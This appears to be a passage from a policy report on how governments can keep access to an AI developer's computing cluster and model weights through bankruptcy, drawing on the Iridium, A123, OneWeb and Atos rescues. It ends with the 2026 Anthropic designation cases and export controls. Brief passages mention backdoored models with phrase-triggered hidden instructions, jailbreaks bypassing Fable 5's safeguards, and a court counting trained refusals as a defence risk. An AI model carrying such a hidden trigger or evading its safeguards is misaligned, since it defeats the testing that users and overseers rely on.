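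The government has the better argument when it issues a new order after the bankruptcy filing and pays the market rate. Such an order doesn't hold the estate to an old bargain, and the payments help keep the site open. An order issued before the filing at $2.50 an hour, when the market price is $4.95, looks much more like a contract the estate should be free to reject. A company with no money for power can't carry out even a valid order, so the government should offer to pay in advance.

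### The sale

A bankrupt company often sells its business within a few months under section 363. Creditors normally get at least 21 days' notice, but a court can shorten this. Section 363(f) allows a sale free and clear of someone's interest on several grounds, including that the holder consents or that a court could compel the holder to accept money instead. The second ground is a serious problem for a call-up right with a repayment clause.

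The lender's consent matters most in the hypothetical case, because the accelerators will not sell for enough to repay the lender. The lender can also bid the debt it is owed and take the machines without paying cash. A state that wants the call-up to survive should therefore negotiate with the lender as well as the bidders. If a bidder takes an assignment of the contract, the state keeps its access on the old terms.

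A party with a right to keep using a bankrupt owner's property can lose that right if it doesn't object when the property is sold. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003), a tenant had a long lease on a warehouse at a steel mill. The bankruptcy code would have let it stay if the owner had rejected the lease. But the owner sold the mill free and clear, the tenant did not object, and a federal appeals court held that the sale had ended the tenant's rights. The law firm Baker Donelson expects a licensee's rights under section 365(n) generally to survive a sale. The state should still object before the hearing and ask the court to name its licence, its escrow agreement and the call-up in the sale order, because a completed sale to a good-faith buyer is hard to undo.

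A buyer of a bankrupt company's assets is still subject to other laws. When the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data in 2025, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court held that bankruptcy law did not displace state privacy law, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The court also appointed a privacy ombudsman, under a procedure Congress created for personal data. The bankruptcy code has no similar procedure for model weights, so officials have to rely on export controls or on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviewed the sale of the battery maker A123.

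A golden share is less reliable in bankruptcy than in an ordinary sale. A court may approve a sale that shareholders oppose, particularly if the lenders will lose money and the shares are worthless. Courts have also disagreed about whether a shareholder can veto a bankruptcy filing. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce a veto that a lender had obtained through a single share. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a veto held by an investor with a genuine stake. A government share with no economic value looks more like the lender's share than the investor's.

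### What the state collects

Suppose the 40,000 accelerators fetch $600 million. The lender receives all of it and still has an unsecured claim for the other $400 million. The state has an unsecured claim for $60 million, and suppliers, customers and other creditors have claims for $440 million, making $900 million in total. After the costs of the case and priority claims, suppose the estate has $50 million left from its other assets:

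$50 million ÷ $900 million = 5.56 cents for each dollar owed

$60 million × 5.56 percent = about $3.3 million

The state would receive about $3.3 million, perhaps after a year or more. That would be enough to rent 8,000 accelerators for about a week at $2.50 an hour each.

Arguing for higher damages would not help the state much. If it proved another $40 million in replacement computing costs, its claim would be $100 million out of $940 million, and it would receive about $5.3 million. The state would gain more if the weights sold for a higher price and no lender had a lien on them. An extra $200 million from the sale would raise the payment on its original claim to $16.7 million.

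### Stronger positions

The state could do better if it secured its claim before the developer got into financial trouble. The table uses the same sale, in which each accelerator sells for $15,000 and the 8,000 reserved ones for $120 million in total.

| State's position | What it collects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured claim for $60 million | $3.3 million | Shares the little that is left |
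| Second lien on the accelerators | $3.3 million | The first lender takes the whole price |
| First lien on the 8,000 accelerators | $60 million | The lender must agree to rank behind it |
| DPA loan under H.R. 7688, $60 million outstanding, adequate collateral | $60 million | The bill is not law and covers only loans |
| The same loan with worthless collateral | Up to $50 million | A court may not apply the priority as written |
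| Grant that paid half the cost of the 8,000 accelerators | $60 million | The grant rules must apply to the company |
| Title under progress payments | The goods themselves | Seldom covers general-purpose machines |

A first lien has to be perfected, usually by a public filing, or the estate can set it aside. A lien taken for an old debt within 90 days before the bankruptcy may also be set aside. The state should therefore take its lien when it pays for the security features, since asking for one after the developer starts missing payments may be too late.

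H.R. 7688 would strengthen the government's position as a lender by requiring a first-priority lien for DPA loans. The manager of the DPA Fund, currently the defence secretary according to the Congressional Research Service, would choose the collateral. Under the House text, the lien would attach when the government paid out the loan and would count as perfected immediately. If the collateral did not cover the debt, the remainder would rank ahead of all other unsecured claims.

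A lien that needs no public filing is convenient for the government but risky for private lenders, who might not know about it. A lender already secured on the accelerators could also argue that a later government lien took its property and required compensation. The lien would protect the state's $100 million for security features only if officials had made that money a DPA loan.

Under federal grant rules (2 CFR 200.313), a recipient holds title to equipment bought with a grant but may not pledge it without the agency's approval. If the recipient sells valuable equipment, the agency is generally entitled to the same share of the price as it paid of the original cost. If the agency had paid $100 million towards a $200 million block of accelerators that later sold for $120 million, it would be entitled to $60 million.

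Under 2 CFR 200.316, a recipient holds property bought with a federal grant in trust for the project's beneficiaries, and the granting agency can require a public notice of its interest. In *In re Joliet-Will County Community Action Agency* (1988), a federal appeals court kept federal grant money and property bought with it out of a bankrupt community agency's estate, because the grants had tightly controlled their use. A court might treat a commercial developer differently if the developer ran grant-funded machines mainly for its own profit.

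These grant rules apply mainly to public bodies, universities and non-profit groups, so an agency funding a company should write the rules into the award. The White House budget office has proposed changes to the federal grant rules. Congress has blocked the changes until 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Officials should check the wording before they sign.

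Progress payments are payments the government makes while a contractor is still working. The standard federal clause for them gives the government title to materials, unfinished products and special tools that belong to the contract. Courts disagree about what that title means. The Court of Claims treated it as a lien ranking ahead of other creditors' claims in *Marine Midland Bank v. United States* (1982), but a federal appeals court treated it as ownership in *In re American Pouch Foods* (1985). The clause could protect the government's claim to servers a company was building for the Pentagon, but it would suit the hypothetical cluster poorly because that cluster's accelerators serve many customers.

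### Administration in England

In English administration, an insolvency practitioner, called the administrator, takes over the company from its directors. A moratorium stops creditors from enforcing security or repossessing leased machines without the administrator's consent or the court's permission. The administrator can decline to perform a call-up contract, which normally leaves the state with an unsecured claim. The administrator can also sell some assets free of a lender's charge, sometimes only with the court's approval, and the lender then has a claim on the proceeds. Suppliers generally may not use the company's insolvency as a reason to end their contracts, but this restriction does not cover customers, so the state could still use a termination clause. English law has no equivalent of section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, so a state that wants to keep using a model depends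 more heavily on the wording of its licence and on having a copy before the administrator is appointed.

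## How governments have handled failing strategic companies

A government that secures few rights over a company before the company fails has to bargain for them afterwards. The United States, Britain and France have each done this with companies that ran satellites, made batteries or built supercomputers. None of the four companies described here was an AI developer, although the French one also built servers for AI.

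### Iridium

Iridium, backed mainly by the electronics company Motorola, ran a satellite phone network with 66 satellites. It declared bankruptcy in August 1999, months after its launch, according to the Clinton Library. The Pentagon wanted the network to survive because no other system in low orbit covered the whole globe, but it had bought equipment and no rights over the network. It had about 800 handsets, costing up to $3,000 each, and a secure gateway in Hawaii, according to Jackson (2000), in *Iridium halts service; feds seek alternatives*.

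Iridium ended commercial service on 17 March 2000 after failing to find an investor. The bankruptcy court let it use its lenders' cash collateral to start bringing the satellites down, according to Nextgov's *DOD out millions with Iridium* (2000). Motorola, which operated the satellites, planned to destroy them all unless a suitable buyer appeared.

A group led by Dan Colussy, a former president of Pan Am, eventually bought the network for $25 million. Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) valued the satellites at $5 billion, 200 times what the group paid. The court ordered the sale on 22 November 2000 (Department of Defense, 2000). In early December the Pentagon awarded the new owner, Iridium Satellite, a two-year service contract worth $72 million, almost three times the purchase price, which gave the company an income from the start.

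The contract was not enough to save the network, because Motorola feared claims if a satellite later fell on someone. Its insurance covered an immediate descent but not one after the sale. Under Iridium Satellite's *Indemnification Contract*, the government agreed to cover claims against Motorola that neither insurance nor Boeing, the new operator, would pay. The indemnity has no stated ceiling and lasts until the satellites come to rest on the ground. Officials relied on Public Law 85-804, which lets some agencies make such promises for national defence. The same law might support an indemnity for an attack on a computing cluster if officials could show the risk was unusually hazardous.

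In return, the government could order the new owner and Boeing to bring the satellites down at their own expense if:

- the owner went bankrupt or let its insurance lapse;
- it sold the company or a major asset, or replaced Boeing as operator;
- it failed to give a required notice, such as 60 days' warning of a sale;
- eight and a half years had passed, or seven years in orbit for an individual satellite.

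This control right let the government destroy the network but not use it, so the government also needed the service contract. The sale trigger was probably the most valuable one. Few buyers would pay for satellites that the government could order out of orbit, so a buyer would want official agreement first. The bankruptcy trigger might not have been enforceable.

### A123 Systems

A123 Systems made lithium-ion batteries for cars, power grids and the armed forces. The US government had announced a grant of about $250 million for its factories, but A123 had received only $132 million when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2012, according to Financier Worldwide. The government owned no shares but could veto foreign buyers through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

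Johnson Controls, an American car-parts company, first offered $125 million for A123's automotive battery business, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *A123 Wins Bankruptcy Court Approval of Asset Sale*. It later bid jointly with NEC of Japan. The Chinese car-parts group Wanxiang beat them in the December auction with a bid of $256.6 million for most of A123, according to Skadden (2013).

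A123 sold its government business separately to Navitas Systems of Illinois for $2.25 million, less than 1 percent of the combined price of the two sales. The National Law Review reported that Navitas got the Ann Arbor site and its staff, the unit's patents and 11 engineers from the automotive business. The court approved both sales on 11 December, but the main one still needed CFIUS approval, according to Automotive Fleet (2012).

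CFIUS cleared the sale seven weeks later, on 29 January 2013. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thought A123 had probably separated the government business to make clearance easier, but could not tell whether officials had asked for this. The Treasury declined even to confirm the decision (Chase, 2013, *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale*).

The government spent no new money and withheld the rest of the grant. International Business Times' *China's Wanxiang Gets Nod to Acquire US Battery Maker A123 Systems* reported that critics doubted A123's military technology could be separated from its commercial technology. The sale kept the military work under American ownership, but Wanxiang got the factories that the grant had helped to build.

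### OneWeb

OneWeb, a London-based company building a network of low-orbit broadband satellites, filed for bankruptcy in New York in March 2020 after its main investor, SoftBank, stopped funding it. The British government, which had no shares in the company, invested $500 million, as did the Indian group Bharti. The business secretary had to order the government's investment in writing because his department's senior official could not confirm that it was good value for money.

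The Stack reported that one motive for Britain's stake in OneWeb was to carry a navigation service on its satellites, after Brexit had reduced Britain's access to the EU's Galileo system. When OneWeb left bankruptcy in November 2020, Britain held ordinary shares and a special share with extra rights. The French satellite company Eutelsat bought into OneWeb in 2021, and Eutelsat, Britain, Bharti and SoftBank were each to hold about 24 percent (OneWeb, 2021).

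OneWeb and Eutelsat merged in September 2023. Britain and the other investors exchanged their ordinary "A" shares in OneWeb for shares in Eutelsat, as set out in Eutelsat's *Exemption Document to the Obligation to Publish a Prospectus* (2023). But Britain kept its single "B" share in OneWeb, which became a Eutelsat subsidiary. The following terms come from Eutelsat's *Shareholders' Agreement in Relation to OneWeb Holdings Limited* (2023):

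- Britain has certain vetoes. ISPreview (2022) reported that they would cover moving the headquarters abroad and selling services that could endanger national security.
- OneWeb stays headquartered in Britain, and the group runs most of its low-orbit business through it, including the next generation of satellites.
- Britain has first refusal on spare room for extra equipment aboard the satellites, at market price.
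- OneWeb adopts certain security standards that the government recommends.

Britain also kept rights over the use of the network for national security, according to the UK government's *OneWeb merger with Eutelsat* (2022). The merger could have ended all these rights if they had been attached to the ordinary shares.

In July 2025 Britain agreed to invest another €163 million to keep its stake in Eutelsat at 10.89 percent. Eutelsat (2025) said the French state planned to hold 29.65 percent after the same fundraising. The science secretary, Kyle (2025), told Parliament in *Eutelsat Investment Update* that Eutelsat had also promised the government priority access to services in certain contracts. Of Britain's rights, this is the closest to a right to call up the company's services, and Britain seems to have gained it only with the second payment.

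### Atos and Bull

The French IT group Atos bought the computer maker Bull in 2014. Bull's supercomputers help France simulate nuclear warheads, which it stopped testing in 1996. By spring 2024 Atos had €4.9 billion of debt, most of it due by the end of 2025. The state could screen foreign buyers but owned no shares in Atos. *ATOS* (2024), a report by two French Senate committees, criticised the government for acting late. Most of those involved had wanted the government to step in from the second half of 2022.

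In May 2024 the state lent €50 million to the Bull subsidiary that controlled the sensitive work, according to Atos (2024). The loan was only about 1 percent of the group's debt, but the state negotiated a preference share alongside it. This share gives the state a veto over certain decisions and non-voting representatives on the subsidiary's governing bodies. If an outsider acquires 10 percent of Atos or the subsidiary, or any multiple of 10 percent, and cannot agree with the state on how to protect national interests, the state may buy the sensitive activities.

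The state obtained the rights by contract on 26 June (Atos, *Market Update*, 2024), before the subsidiary, Bull SA, issued the share on 8 November (Atos, *Market update*, 2024). By then, creditors were taking over the parent company under a plan that left existing shareholders owning less than 0.1 percent of it.

The Senate committees had recommended that the state buy a minority stake in the parent. If the state had bought existing shares that spring, the restructuring would have wiped out nearly all of its stake unless it invested more money. The preference share was safer because it was in a subsidiary whose ownership the restructuring did not change.

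The state then bought the supercomputer business. It had first offered €700 million to €1 billion for a wider group of activities, including military systems and cybersecurity products (Atos, 2024). The smaller purchase closed on 31 March 2026 for up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later results (Atos, 2026). The business employs around 3,000 people (The Brussels Times, *French Government completes buyout of Atos’ strategic operations*, 2026).

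The state's new company is called Bull, but the preference share is in Bull SA, a separate company that still belongs to Atos. Bull SA has most of the remaining sensitive work, including military systems. At a sworn hearing in May 2026, the head of the state shareholding agency, Alexis Zajdenweber, said that nobody could buy that work, or a stake in Bull SA, without the state's approval (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

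Aurélie Trouvé, who led the questioning, called the outcome an industrial fiasco because foreign funds now controlled a group with sensitive activities. The Treasury's Claire Cheremetinski replied that the state should not have to pay off about €5 billion of debt for the benefit of creditors. Cheremetinski has the better argument on cost, but Trouvé's concern goes beyond sales. A veto can stop the new owners from selling the military business, but it can't make them invest in it.

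### What made a rescue cheap or costly

| Case | Rights before the failure | Paid or promised | Obtained | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium | Handsets and a gateway, but no control over the satellites | $72 million for two years of service; an indemnity for Motorola | Service, and power to order the satellites down | 16 months from bankruptcy to contract |
| A123 | A grant agreement and review of foreign buyers | No new money; $132 million already granted | An American owner for the defence business | 3.5 months from bankruptcy to clearance |
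| OneWeb | No shares | $500 million in 2020; €163 million in 2025 | Shares, vetoes and some rights to use the network | 8 months from bankruptcy to exit |
| Atos | Screening of foreign buyers, but no shares | €50 million loan; €300–404 million purchase | A veto over remaining sensitive work, and the supercomputer business | 23 months from first offer to purchase |

Whether a company had a ready buyer probably made the most difference to how much the government had to do. A123 had two serious bidders, so private money paid its creditors and the government only had to decide whether to approve the winner. Iridium's buyer needed the Pentagon as a customer, and OneWeb's needed Britain as a partner. In France, several attempts to sell a larger part of Atos failed before the state bought its supercomputer business.

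The existing veto helped in A123's case only because the winning bidder was foreign. France could use its screening powers to stop some foreign purchases of Atos businesses, but not to reduce the debt that was forcing Atos to sell.

Separating the defence work also saved money. Navitas paid $2.25 million for A123's government business, and France could buy the supercomputer business without the rest of Atos. But the Pentagon could not buy only a few Iridium satellites, because each one passes over most of the world and coverage depends on the whole network.

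Delay could reduce both the price and the value of what was left. Iridium's network became very cheap while it waited for a buyer, but its commercial customers lost their service. In France, delay left creditors to absorb much of the debt, and staff spent years not knowing who would own their business. Still, the US and French governments paid to get something they could use, whereas Britain at first paid to keep British Steel's furnaces running while the company's ownership was unsettled.

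### Applying the methods to an AI developer

In the earlier bankruptcy example, the hypothetical developer's site cost about $6 million a month to run, and its 40,000 accelerators sold for $600 million. The table shows how taking as long as each government did would affect that example. It uses PitchBook's estimate that a model's lead halves every six to twelve months.

| Same delay as | Months | Share of the model's lead left | Cost of running the site |
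|---|---|---|---|
| A123 | 3.5 | 67–82% | $21 million |
| OneWeb | 8 | 40–63% | $48 million |
| Iridium | 16 | 16–40% | $96 million |
| Atos | 23 | 7–26% | $138 million |

The costs leave out research on new models. A process as slow as Iridium's would probably save a usable cluster and an outdated model.

The Pentagon's approach to Iridium would suit the cluster. A two-year, $72 million government contract would pay a buyer $3 million a month, half the site's running costs. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the state would get full-time use of about 1,640 accelerators. The buyer would need commercial customers for the rest.

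A power to order the weights deleted would resemble the power to bring down the satellites. It would give the state influence over a later sale, because few buyers would pay for a model they might have to delete. But it would be a much weaker safeguard, because an inspector can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of the weights, whereas radar can confirm that a satellite has come down.

If the company were split, as A123 was, the machines would also be easier to separate than the model. An American buyer could take the 8,000 reserved accelerators for $120 million if they could run without the rest of the site. But the same weights may serve both military and commercial customers, in which case a foreign buyer of the commercial version would also get most of the military version's abilities. A separate defence buyer could take only the contracts, the government's data, any custom add-on to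 the model and the staff with security clearances.

If the state bought the developer with a partner, as Britain did with OneWeb, each could pay $300 million for the accelerators. They would also have to pay for new models, and a 100-day training run on the whole cluster would cost them up to $240 million in lost rent. The state might therefore be asked for more money within a year, rather than after five years as Britain was. It should attach its special share to the subsidiary that owns the weights, so that its rights survive a merger of the parent.

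The French method of making a small loan in return for a veto looks the most useful, if the state acts before bankruptcy. The $18 million loan in the bankruptcy example could work this way if the state made it earlier. The developer could put the weights and defence contracts in a subsidiary with no other debts, and give the state a veto in that subsidiary. The state could also have a right to buy the subsidiary if its ownership changed, the weights were exclusively licensed or most of its engineers left. A price formula would save time, because France took 15 months to go from its first offer to a signed purchase agreement.

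None of these methods stops staff from leaving. The Senate committees considered employees the main source of value in a technology company like Atos. At the hypothetical site, a retention bonus of six months' pay for 100 people would cost $15 million at the earlier average of $25,000 a month. That might keep the people who run the machines, but a competitor could easily offer more to the few researchers who know how to train the next model. If the state has the authority, it should make these offers before the bankruptcy filing, because the court may restrict bonuses for executives afterwards.

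Because model weights can be copied, the state could take a licensed copy and let the company fail, an option it lacked in the four cases. This would be much cheaper than a rescue if the state needed only the existing model and already had the software, machines and staff to run it. If it needed better models every year, it would have to keep a developer in business or change supplier.

### Special administration

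Britain has a procedure called special administration for failing companies whose services the public can't easily do without. A special administrator must put continued service first until someone rescues the company or takes over its business, whereas an ordinary administrator tries to rescue the company or get the best result for its creditors.

Parliament has created separate versions for railways, water, energy and several other services. The details differ, but the procedure usually works like this:

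1. Anyone who wants to start ordinary insolvency proceedings must warn the government or the regulator, which then has time to step in.
2. A minister, or the regulator with the minister's consent, asks the court for a special administration order.
3. The court appoints an administrator if the company cannot pay its debts or is likely to be unable to. The usual moratorium on creditors then applies.
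4. The government can lend money to keep the service running, and the company repays it ahead of most other debts.
5. The administrator rescues the company or transfers the business to a new owner. Some versions allow a transfer of contracts and licences without the consent of every other party.

Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway network, entered this kind of administration in October 2001. Trains kept running, and the new company Network Rail took over a year later. Many shareholders believed the government had used the procedure to take their company cheaply, but they lost their case against it in 2005. The energy supplier Bulb entered special administration in November 2021, when wholesale energy prices were very high. The government provided billions of pounds to keep well over a million households supplied until Octopus Energy took over in December 2022.

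The United States has no general equivalent. The closest is the part of its Bankruptcy Code that covers railways. A trustee chosen from a list drawn up by the transportation secretary takes over from the company's managers. Both the trustee and the court must consider the public interest as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders.

### Whether to extend it to AI

Britain's special administration regimes cover neither AI developers nor cloud computing. The main argument for adding them is that ordinary insolvency law protects assets better than it protects users. A court can stop a lender from removing accelerators, but the company may still cut off a hospital or reject the state's call-up. A special administrator could have a duty to keep named services running, carry out the call-up and guard the model weights from the first day. The state could fund this with a loan it has a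 good chance of recovering, instead of having to buy the company.

The case is weaker where customers have alternatives. A household can't switch to another water network, but many businesses could move to another AI model within weeks, so they need time to move rather than a permanent rescue. Some government systems would take much longer to move, particularly classified ones built and tested around a single model.

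Staff are another difficulty. Bulb's administrator could buy energy on the market and supply it through other companies' networks. An AI company's administrator could keep the existing model running with a fairly small team, but might not be able to improve it if the researchers had left. The law would have to define the service as access to the current model, or the administrator might feel obliged to spend public money on training new ones.

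Lenders would object to waiting for their collateral. If the hypothetical cluster lost value as fast as H100 rental prices fell between late 2023 and October 2025, a six-month delay would reduce its $600 million price by about $114 million, or $19 million a month. With the site's running costs, the delay would cost $25 million a month. The administrator could cover this by renting out about 14,000 of the 40,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour. Renting out that many at that price is plausible in a shortage like the one in 2026, but much less so in a slump, when the company is more likely to fail.

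Lenders would also charge higher interest from the start if they thought the procedure might affect them. One extra percentage point on $1 billion of debt would cost the developer $10 million a year. Developers might take greater risks if they expected the state to keep their service running, although shareholders usually lose most of their money in special administration.

A narrow law would meet some of these objections. It could cover only services that ministers had designated in advance, so that lenders knew which loans were affected, and only where users had no ready substitute. The administration could last 90 days unless a court extended it, and the administrator could pay lenders a market rent for the machines it used. This would suit a company that runs a cluster for hospitals or the armed forces. It would do little for a British company that resells access to an American model,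 because the administrator would not have the model's weights and so could not run it.

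## Enforcing the rights and preventing their misuse

The hypothetical developer has promised the state 8,000 accelerators in an emergency and put its model in escrow. Officials can test both arrangements cheaply before an emergency. If they discover a fault only during one, they will need a court or another supplier, and either could take longer than the 90-day call-up.

### Checking that the rights work

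| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Machines that the owner has sold, moved or replaced | Whether the machines work together |
| Audit of records | New liens, lapsed insurance, missing clearances, customer contracts that forbid interruption | Side agreements the developer hides |
| Test restore of the weights | Missing files, wrong software, an outdated or weaker model | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |
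| Call-up drill | Slow handover, network faults, poor paperwork | Failures that appear only after weeks of use |
| Location check on chips | A move abroad | Who is using the chips, and for what |

An inspector can check a random sample of the 8,000 serial numbers instead of all of them. If 5 percent of the machines were missing, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing machine. If 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. The inventory should also record who owns each machine, which lender has a claim on it, and who holds the decryption key for each copy of the model.

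Between full restores, the laboratory can compare hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a whole file, and almost any change to the file changes it. If the hash of the escrow copy matches that of the weights the developer uses to serve customers, the two files are the same. The comparison takes minutes but does not check the inference software or the quality of the model.

Testing also matters for copies that the state already runs. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from defence work, found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was installed on Pentagon systems. Each new version completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it first. The state is therefore most exposed to its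 supplier when it accepts a new version. Testing can show that the new version does the required work, but it cannot rule out a hidden instruction triggered only by a phrase nobody tried.

The developer gets two weeks' notice of the annual drill in the call-up contract, so the drill mostly tests a prepared and willing developer. The state could add an unannounced 24-hour drill on 800 machines, which would cost $48,000 at $2.50 per accelerator-hour.

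A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key. No such check works for model weights, because there may be other copies elsewhere.

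### Remedies when the developer refuses

| Remedy | Likely speed | What the state gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty under the DPA | Months or years | Punishment of a wilful refusal | Small fines |
| Injunction | Days or weeks | An order to supply, or not to sell or delete | Needs someone able to obey it |
| Specific performance | Months | An order to carry out the contract | Courts often prefer damages |
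| Damages | A year or more | Money | No machines or model |
| Step-in | Up to 30 days under the draft lease | Control of the machines | The state must pay and run them |
| Loss of contracts | Days | Pressure on the supplier | Useless if the supplier wants to leave |

The DPA's own maximum penalty for refusing an order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A full call-up of the 8,000 accelerators costs $20,000 an hour, so the fine equals half an hour's rent. General sentencing law can raise the fine to $200,000 for a company, or to twice what the company gained. The prison term may worry executives more, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful, which is difficult when lawyers disagree about whether the DPA covers the order.

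An injunction is more useful. Section 706 of the DPA lets the government ask a court to stop a violation that has begun or is about to begin, and a company that ignores the court can face daily fines for contempt. The fines have to exceed what the company gains by refusing to comply. If the market price were $4.95 an hour and the contract price $2.50, the developer would gain about $470,000 a day by renting the reserved machines to someone else. Both section 706 and the criminal penalty expire with Title I unless Congress renews them.

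Instead of relying on a statute, the government can ask a court for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. Courts grant it mainly when money could not buy a substitute, so the contract should explain in advance why it could not. Courts are also reluctant to supervise a complicated service for months. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts generally requires a contractor to keep working while the two sides argue about money or terms.

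The state could claim the extra cost of renting elsewhere as damages, but this could cancel the developer's gain only if the developer is solvent and another 8,000 connected accelerators are available. Officials should therefore seek an injunction while preparing to step in, and leave damages for later.

### Staff who leave and files that are gone

A court can order a company to meet its obligations, but it will not order its engineers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and American courts have long refused to compel personal service. French law would let the government requisition the engineers, but an unwilling expert can do slow or careless work that an official would struggle to recognise.

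An order also can't restore a deleted model. A court can forbid deletion and punish anyone who disobeys, but this helps only if the order arrives in time. If the weights are encrypted, the developer can make all 2 terabytes unreadable in seconds by destroying every copy of a 32-byte key.

Several arrangements reduce these risks:

- The laboratory keeps the escrow deposit on storage that nobody can alter or erase before a set date, with a second copy at another site. Since the developer deposits each new version within 30 days of release, the state would lose at most the latest release and any training still under way.
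- The developer writes operating instructions, and one drill a year takes place without its five most senior engineers. If the remaining staff can't start the cluster, the instructions are inadequate.
- A second company, whose staff already have clearances, takes part in the drills and agrees to run the machines if the developer cannot.
- The developer pays retention bonuses to named operators, with the state sharing the cost.

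The second operator is probably the most valuable for the cluster, though it would be little help in training the next model.

### The designation of Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on a supplier with powers designed for other purposes. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that nobody doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel the company's services, which would have treated them as essential.

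The formal determinations followed on 3 March under two statutes with similar purposes but different wording. Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest wording | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
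| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to decide in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He wrote that no such measures were available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had examined the alternatives. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary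 for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

The timing also weakened the government's case. Michael's four-page memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

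Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that FASCSA challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days of the notice. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during a war.

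In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that FASCSA concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. The court counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It therefore found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also held that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

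The statutes differ, so the courts could define a risk differently without contradicting each other, but they can't both be right about why the government acted. Lin's account of the motive is more persuasive, because the announcement came before the evidence and the negotiations continued after it. The D.C. Circuit has the stronger point about future versions, because a supplier that can't change an installed model can still train its replacement to refuse requests. Lin would reply that this is true of every AI supplier.

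On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

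Until then, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and remove it if the Pentagon tells them to (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), but the Pentagon still has no right to an unrestricted version of Claude.

### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June because officials had learned that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning bypass its safeguards, days after its release. Insurance Journal described the order as the most significant government incursion yet into an AI company's operations. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that the same approach could stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

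The government was reasonably concerned because Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding software flaws. But people find ways around the safeguards of most models, so a rule that treats any jailbreak as sufficient grounds for controls would let officials choose which company to stop. The executive order signed ten days earlier had also stated that it did not create a licensing regime for AI models. The company negotiated with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

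A court challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review. That leaves mainly claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. Export controls are faster than the DPA and harder for a company to contest, which makes them attractive to an official who wants leverage.

Michael, by then a member of the president's "super intelligence" task force, later said the administration would use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. This is close to the purpose of export control if cooperation means fixing a security flaw, but if it means accepting the Pentagon's contract terms, the administration would be using a law about foreign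 access to win a domestic negotiation.

### The account of pressure on Nvidia

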